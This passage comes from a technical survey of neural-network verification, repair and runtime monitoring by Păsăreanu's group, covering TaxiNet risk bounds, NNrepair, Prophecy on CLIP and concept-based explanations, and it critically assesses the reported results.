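(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The term A₁b₂ is the probability of getting through the first scenario and then failing in the second. Each summary is computed only once, which took 80 seconds for both TaxiNet scenarios. Any sequence of scenarios then needs only matrix multiplication. Without this method, PRISM took 482 seconds to analyze 64 bright scenarios in a row.

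The table gives the highest possible risk over two scenarios of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the center line and heading straight.

| Lighting | Risk of an unsafe state |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled row corresponds to the 2023 method without its guard. Its risk estimate is ten times too high in good light and little more than half the model's true figure in the dark.

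The other case study is a simulated model race car that steers using laser distance measurements. The scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight sections, and failure means hitting the edge of the track or taking too long. From a good start, the risk of failure is at most 6.9% over four right turns and at most 33.8% over four left turns, so a designer might let the car race clockwise but not counterclockwise.

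Operators often cannot predict the order of conditions, so the paper gives a rule that covers any order. Suppose that each scenario has a risk of at most ε whenever its starting distribution satisfies some condition φ, and that the ending distribution, given that the aircraft is still safe, also satisfies φ. Then k scenarios in any order have a risk of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a mix of bright and dark scenarios, the team proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives bounds of 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, too high to be of much practical use. For bright scenarios only, they proved it with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10% for ten scenarios.

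On straight track the rule gives a risk of zero for any distance. This may be too low, because the model assigns probability zero to any error missing from the test data. The team simulated 1,000 observations per state, and an error with a true rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of never appearing among them. The analysis also assumes that error rates depend only on the condition and the current state, so it doesn't cover errors that persist from frame to frame. In the model, lighting changes abruptly from one condition to the other, and the race car always has correct information about which kind of track section it is on. Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" and expect more accurate models to give lower ones.

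### Whether measured probabilities can support a guarantee

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that evidence about individual components does not by itself show that the complete system is safe, and that engineers who combine probabilistic results must keep track of each result's assumptions about inputs and models. These points apply to the TaxiNet studies, where PRISM's calculation is rigorous but the error rates that go into it are estimates. The proof is therefore about the Markov chain, and the evidence that the chain represents the aircraft is only statistical.

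Păsăreanu and her collaborators largely concede this. They call the 2023 results probabilistic guarantees and name changes in the distribution of images as an open problem. Watson and colleagues defend measured error rates because verifiers generally cannot handle large perception networks, realistic sensors are hard to model, and a contract does not quantify the risk when the network fails to meet it. This is a good argument for using the method to compare designs, since the difference between 3% and 55% would remain even with considerable errors in the data. It is weaker for certification, where the absolute figure matters and the confidence intervals covered only three steps.

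Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present ScenicProver, an alternative that tracks which evidence supports which claim. They cite the 2018 white paper and the February 2023 case study as earlier compositional work but point out that neither provides a general framework for arbitrary systems. The user writes a contract for each component and supports it with a proof checked by the program Lean, simulation tests, or an explicit assumption. The tool combines the results into an assurance case, a structured safety argument of the kind regulators review. For instance, if one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

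The main example is again emergency braking. The car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The example assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is at least 1.8 meters wide, and the laser's in clear weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera is wrong. This covers 35% of the simulated scenes without any testing, and the tool can spend all its simulation time on the rest. After eight hours it had established, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Without the guarantees, the same amount of testing established a minimum of 91.55%. In a similar study of a drone, the minimum was 99.81% with guarantees and 99.61% without.

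ScenicProver tests complete simulated runs, so its results don't depend on errors in successive frames being independent. However, the braking example models the camera's output as the true distance plus random noise, rather than using a trained network such as TaxiNet. Vin and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that the brakes perform as required at least 99% of the time. They left a larger industrial case study to future work.

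## 2021 to 2026: repair, monitoring and explanations in human concepts

An activation rule describes what happens inside a network when it correctly identifies a class, so a departure from the rule can indicate a fault. From 2021 on, Păsăreanu's group used these rules to repair networks and flag doubtful outputs during operation. For this work, they mostly relied on rules learned from data, which they did not prove.

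### NNrepair: changing a few weights

Retraining a faulty network is expensive and can alter behavior that was fine before. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, instead changed a few weights in one layer of an image classifier. A repair needs an oracle, meaning a source for the right answer. At the last layer the correct label serves as the oracle, but nobody knows in advance what values the neurons of a hidden layer should have. NNrepair therefore takes the highest-support rule for the correct class as its oracle there:

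1. Compare a misclassified input with the rule for its true class. Any neuron whose on/off status differs from the rule is suspect.
2. For each connection into a suspect neuron, compare the average strength of its signal on misclassified and on correctly classified inputs. The connections with the largest excess on misclassified inputs are suspect too.
3. Add an unknown δ to each suspect weight, and write the neuron's incoming value as a formula in the δs.
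4. Use the solver Z3 to find small δs for which the misclassified inputs, and a sample of correctly classified ones, all satisfy the rule.
5. Repeat this for every class, then combine the resulting networks, for example by averaging the changed weights or by a vote.

For step 3, the team translated the network into Java and ran it through Symbolic PathFinder, the tool Păsăreanu had built for flight software.

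In the paper's example, every input that the network correctly assigns to class 0 turns neuron N2 off and neuron N3 on. The input (1.5, 2) also belongs to class 0, but it turns both neurons on and the network assigns it to class 1. N2 is therefore suspect, and so is one of its two incoming weights, which equals −1.5. The two neurons that feed N2 output 2.5 and 2.75 for this input, so N2 receives

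2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 = 0.875 + 2.75δ.

N2 is off if this is zero or less, which requires δ to be at most about −0.32. With δ = −0.4, the network assigns the input to class 0 and still correctly classifies the four inputs it classified correctly before.

The team tried NNrepair on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. An attacker had poisoned some of the networks by adding a white square to some training images, so those networks learned to give a fixed wrong label whenever the square appeared. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

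| Test images | Accuracy before | Rule-based repair | Last-layer repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weaker network | 96.34% | +0.20 | 0 |
| MNIST, stronger network | 98.89% | +0.02 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.04% | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| MNIST with the white square | 10.38% | +1.81 | +45.56 |
| CIFAR-10 with the white square | 15.89% | +0.81 | +3.77 |
| MNIST with adversarial perturbations | 28.37% | +3.87 | +10.40 |

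The only large gain came from last-layer repair, which does not use activation rules as its oracle. Rule-based repair gained 3.87 points on adversarial digits but lost 4.15 on ordinary digits. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the setting that did best on those same test images. Z3 guarantees only that the inputs it received satisfy the rule, and Usman and colleagues state that the method gives no formal guarantees.

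*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) left the network unchanged and used rules learned from misclassified inputs to flag poisoned images during operation. It caught 95% of poisoned traffic-sign images, but it needs some labeled poisoned images in advance. On MNIST, its detection rate fell from 86% to 54% with 50 of them instead of 1,250.

### Monitors that predict errors

Most errors occur without an attacker or a white square. The TaxiNet guard used activation rules to predict such errors in one system. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared three general-purpose monitors, including one by Gopinath and Păsăreanu, who co-wrote the paper. Each monitor analyzes a trained network offline and then predicts, for every new input, whether the network's output is correct.

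SelfChecker, from 2021, estimates how the values in each layer are distributed for each class in the training data. For a new input, it finds the class that best fits the values in each layer and raises an alarm if that class differs from the network's output in most of the selected layers. In its developers' tests on images, it flagged 61% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones.

DeepInfer works backward from a condition on the output to conditions on the input features. It then counts how often a new input violates those conditions and compares the count with thresholds taken from validation data.

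The third monitor is Prophecy, the group's tool for learning activation rules. At each layer, it learns one set of rules for correct outputs and another for incorrect ones. It combines the layers' results by vote and returns "uncertain" if there is a tie.

DeepInfer generally did best on both tabular data and images, although the team had to modify it to handle images. Prophecy was the only one that worked on both without changes, and SelfChecker used the most computing resources. This ranking is tentative because Pinconschi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the published results of the two outside tools, even on the data their developers had used, and found that the tools computed metrics with the same name differently. They built a common test framework, TrustDNN, to address this. All three monitors also work mainly on inputs that resemble the training data, so they are least dependable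 when conditions change and a vehicle most needs them.

### Prophecy and the test on CLIP

In 2019, users of Prophecy had to edit its code by hand and call the solver separately. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a version of the tool with one command to learn rules, one to prove them with Marabou and one to monitor new inputs. Rules can now set a threshold on a neuron's value as well as require the neuron to be on or off.

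The proofs cover fewer inputs than the rules do. Prophecy finds the range of values that each pixel and each neuron in the layer takes across the training inputs that satisfy a rule, and Marabou checks the rule only within those ranges. If that check fails, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of a single training input and, if necessary, fixes the pixels too. The last check always succeeds because it covers only one image, so a user has to look at which check produced the proof.

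On a small MNIST network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, on the first and widest check. The rule covers 4,332 training images, about 81% of those the network correctly classified as a 5. This was probably an easy case. The rule's conditions apply to a ten-neuron layer, apparently the output layer, where each neuron holds the score of one digit. They require the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and cap the scores of eight other digits below that, so Marabou only had to prove that 9 could not score higher than 5.

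A rule for the digit 2 at the preceding layer, which has 32 neurons, was harder to verify. Marabou proved that the network never classifies images within the ranges as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The rule covers 917 training images, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

The team also tried Prophecy on a much larger model, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors in one shared space, where an image lies close to its caption. To classify an image, it compares the image with captions such as "an image of a truck" and picks the closest. On 5,173 images of cars and trucks, it was 98.12% accurate. Gopinath and colleagues took the 97 images it got wrong and 400 that it got right, and used the values at one of CLIP's inner layers to learn rules that distinguish the two groups.

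They report two rules, each with 100% precision on the training images. That figure carries no information, because Prophecy keeps only rules that make no mistakes on the training data. Such rules are easy to find by chance here, since the layer has 263,168 values and there were only about 348 training images. The reported percentages imply the following counts for the test images:

| Rule | Covers, of 100 correct cases | Covers, of 49 incorrect cases |
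|---|---|---|
| "CLIP is correct" | 69 | 34 |
| "CLIP is incorrect" | 7 | 4 |

The first rule covers 69% of both groups, so it does not separate them. The second was right in 4 of 11 cases, or 36%, which is close to the one-third share of errors among the test images. In the full set of images, where CLIP is wrong less than 2% of the time, about 98% of the second rule's alarms would be false.

The test results do not support the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that the rules "show potential" for capturing the logic behind CLIP's behavior. In an appendix, they tried to improve the rules by treating cars and trucks separately, which gave two rules for errors instead of one. Together these were right in 4 of 12 cases and again caught 4 of the 49 errors. The experiment does show that Prophecy can process a model of this size quickly, since it learned the rules in 81 seconds.

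### From neurons to concepts

One condition in the CLIP rules is that neuron 139,445 has a value of at most −1.788. Even if such a rule were reliable, an engineer could not compare it with a requirement, because requirements concern things like wheels and runway markings. Feature-guided analysis, which Gopinath, Păsăreanu and colleagues introduced in 2023, was a first step toward solving this problem. It uses Prophecy to learn rules whose postcondition is a feature that people understand, rather than a class. Learning these rules requires images labeled with each feature.

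In 2024, Ravi Mangal, Păsăreanu and others found a way to avoid most of that labeling by using CLIP as a translator. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) explains the method and builds on it. Boyue Caroline Hu, then at the University of Toronto, wrote it with Gopinath, Păsăreanu, Mangal and others.

The method splits a vision network into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector z of internal values, and a head, which turns z into a class. A linear map

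r(z) = Mz + d

converts z into a vector in CLIP's space. To find M and d, one runs many images through both models and makes r(z) as close as possible to the vector CLIP computes for the same image. Nobody has to label the images with concepts. The concept vector for "wheels" is the average of CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention wheels.

An image satisfies "wheels > ears" if the direction of r(z) is closer to that of "wheels" than to that of "ears". A requirement can then state that any image the network classifies as a truck must satisfy "wheels > ears". The aim of the 2024 work was to prove such requirements formally. Such a proof would concern the network's internal values as translated by CLIP, so it would depend on how accurate the map and the concept vectors are.

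Hu and colleagues used the same comparisons for debugging. They studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the RIVAL10 dataset, which has ten classes such as truck, ship and deer. The network misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of those correctly from the images directly, and for these the team could test whether the error came from ResNet18's encoder or its head. They passed the encoder's output through the map and used CLIP to classify the result. If this classification was wrong, they attributed the error to the encoder; if it was correct, they attributed the error to the head. They found 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors.

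To check the diagnosis, they damaged the network on purpose by randomizing some of its weights.

| Where they randomized weights | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| in the head | 101 | 4,571 |
| in one block inside the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method picked out the damaged part in the first two cases but the wrong part in the third. The concept comparisons also suggested that the encoder had trouble with wheels and text on trucks, but only eight truck images had encoder errors.

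At run time, the monitor records which of 324 concept comparisons a new image satisfies. It flags the image if this pattern is more like the patterns from past errors than those from past correct outputs. The monitor detected 68% of images altered by one common adversarial attack and wrongly flagged 21% of clean images.

The results for ordinary misclassifications conflict. The introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, while the results table gives rates between 50% and 100% for the ten classes and a total of 16.3%, although no average of those rates can be below 50%. The test had only about 41 misclassified images, or roughly four per class, so the rates for single classes are also unreliable. In the equine class, the monitor flagged 92% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

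Hu and colleagues point out that CLIP alone could monitor the network but would be too slow to run during operation. Their version of CLIP was also only 14.8% accurate on images with altered brightness, which would be a serious weakness for a camera on an aircraft.

### Which concepts a prediction depends on

If truck images satisfy "wheels > ears", this does not show that the network uses wheels to recognize trucks. To test for that, one can erase a concept from the internal values and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this for sets of concepts and define two kinds of explanation:

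- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that suffices for the prediction. As long as the network keeps these concepts, the prediction stays the same whichever other concepts one erases.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction while all the others stay in place.

A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. "Harbor" alone was sufficient for some images that a network correctly classified as ships, as was "forest" for some images of deer. For other ship images, the prediction changed after the team erased "bay" and "countryside" together. "Countryside" had a negative sign there, meaning that the image's vector pointed away from that concept. These explanations suggest that the networks recognize some objects partly by their surroundings, which would be a problem if a network had to recognize a ship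 in dry dock.

The team tested CLIP and two standard classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, on RIVAL10 and on satellite images. A single image can have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few explanations cover most images. In each of the four groups of images that the paper discusses in detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one of the erasure methods. Explanations of one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. These figures exclude any image for which the procedure failed to preserve the original prediction even when it kept every concept.

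The team used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge which concepts were relevant to each class. Most explanations contained at least some relevant concepts, but many also contained irrelevant ones. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for satellite images of cropland.

The strength of an explanation depends first on an assumption called monotonicity. With a vocabulary of three concepts, "harbor", "bay" and "forest", showing that "harbor" is sufficient takes four tests of the network: one with both other concepts erased, one with each erased alone, and one with neither erased. With 300 concepts, it would take 2²⁹⁹ tests. Monotonicity means that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. If this holds, a single test with everything except "harbor" erased is enough. The team's algorithms use this single test.

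The assumption does not always hold. The team took sets that had passed the single test and restored up to ten other concepts, one at a time in random order. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of these checks, depending on the network and the class. Canizales and colleagues take this as support for the assumption in a probabilistic sense. But each failed check is a counterexample, because the set was not sufficient for that image. An "abductive" explanation in their results is therefore one that was sufficient in most of the combinations tried.

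Contrastive explanations have a firmer basis, because one can erase a set of concepts and directly observe whether the network's prediction changes. Canizales and colleagues also prove that the simpler definition gives the same minimal sets whether or not monotonicity holds.

Both kinds also depend on the erasure method. Ideally, erasing one concept leaves the strength of all others unchanged, but real methods may alter them. The three methods the paper compares give quite different results. For images of cars, the same search algorithm found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image with one method, 92 with another and none with the third before time ran out. One method often changed VGG19's predictions even when it had erased nothing, so the team did not use it on that network.

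An explanation can contain only concepts from the chosen vocabulary, which had between 150 and 300 entries. If a network relies on something outside that vocabulary, no explanation will include it and the erasure methods do not target it. The explanations also pass through the linear map to CLIP and back. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations of the three networks, and Canizales and colleagues suspect that the map, rather than the network, may be responsible.
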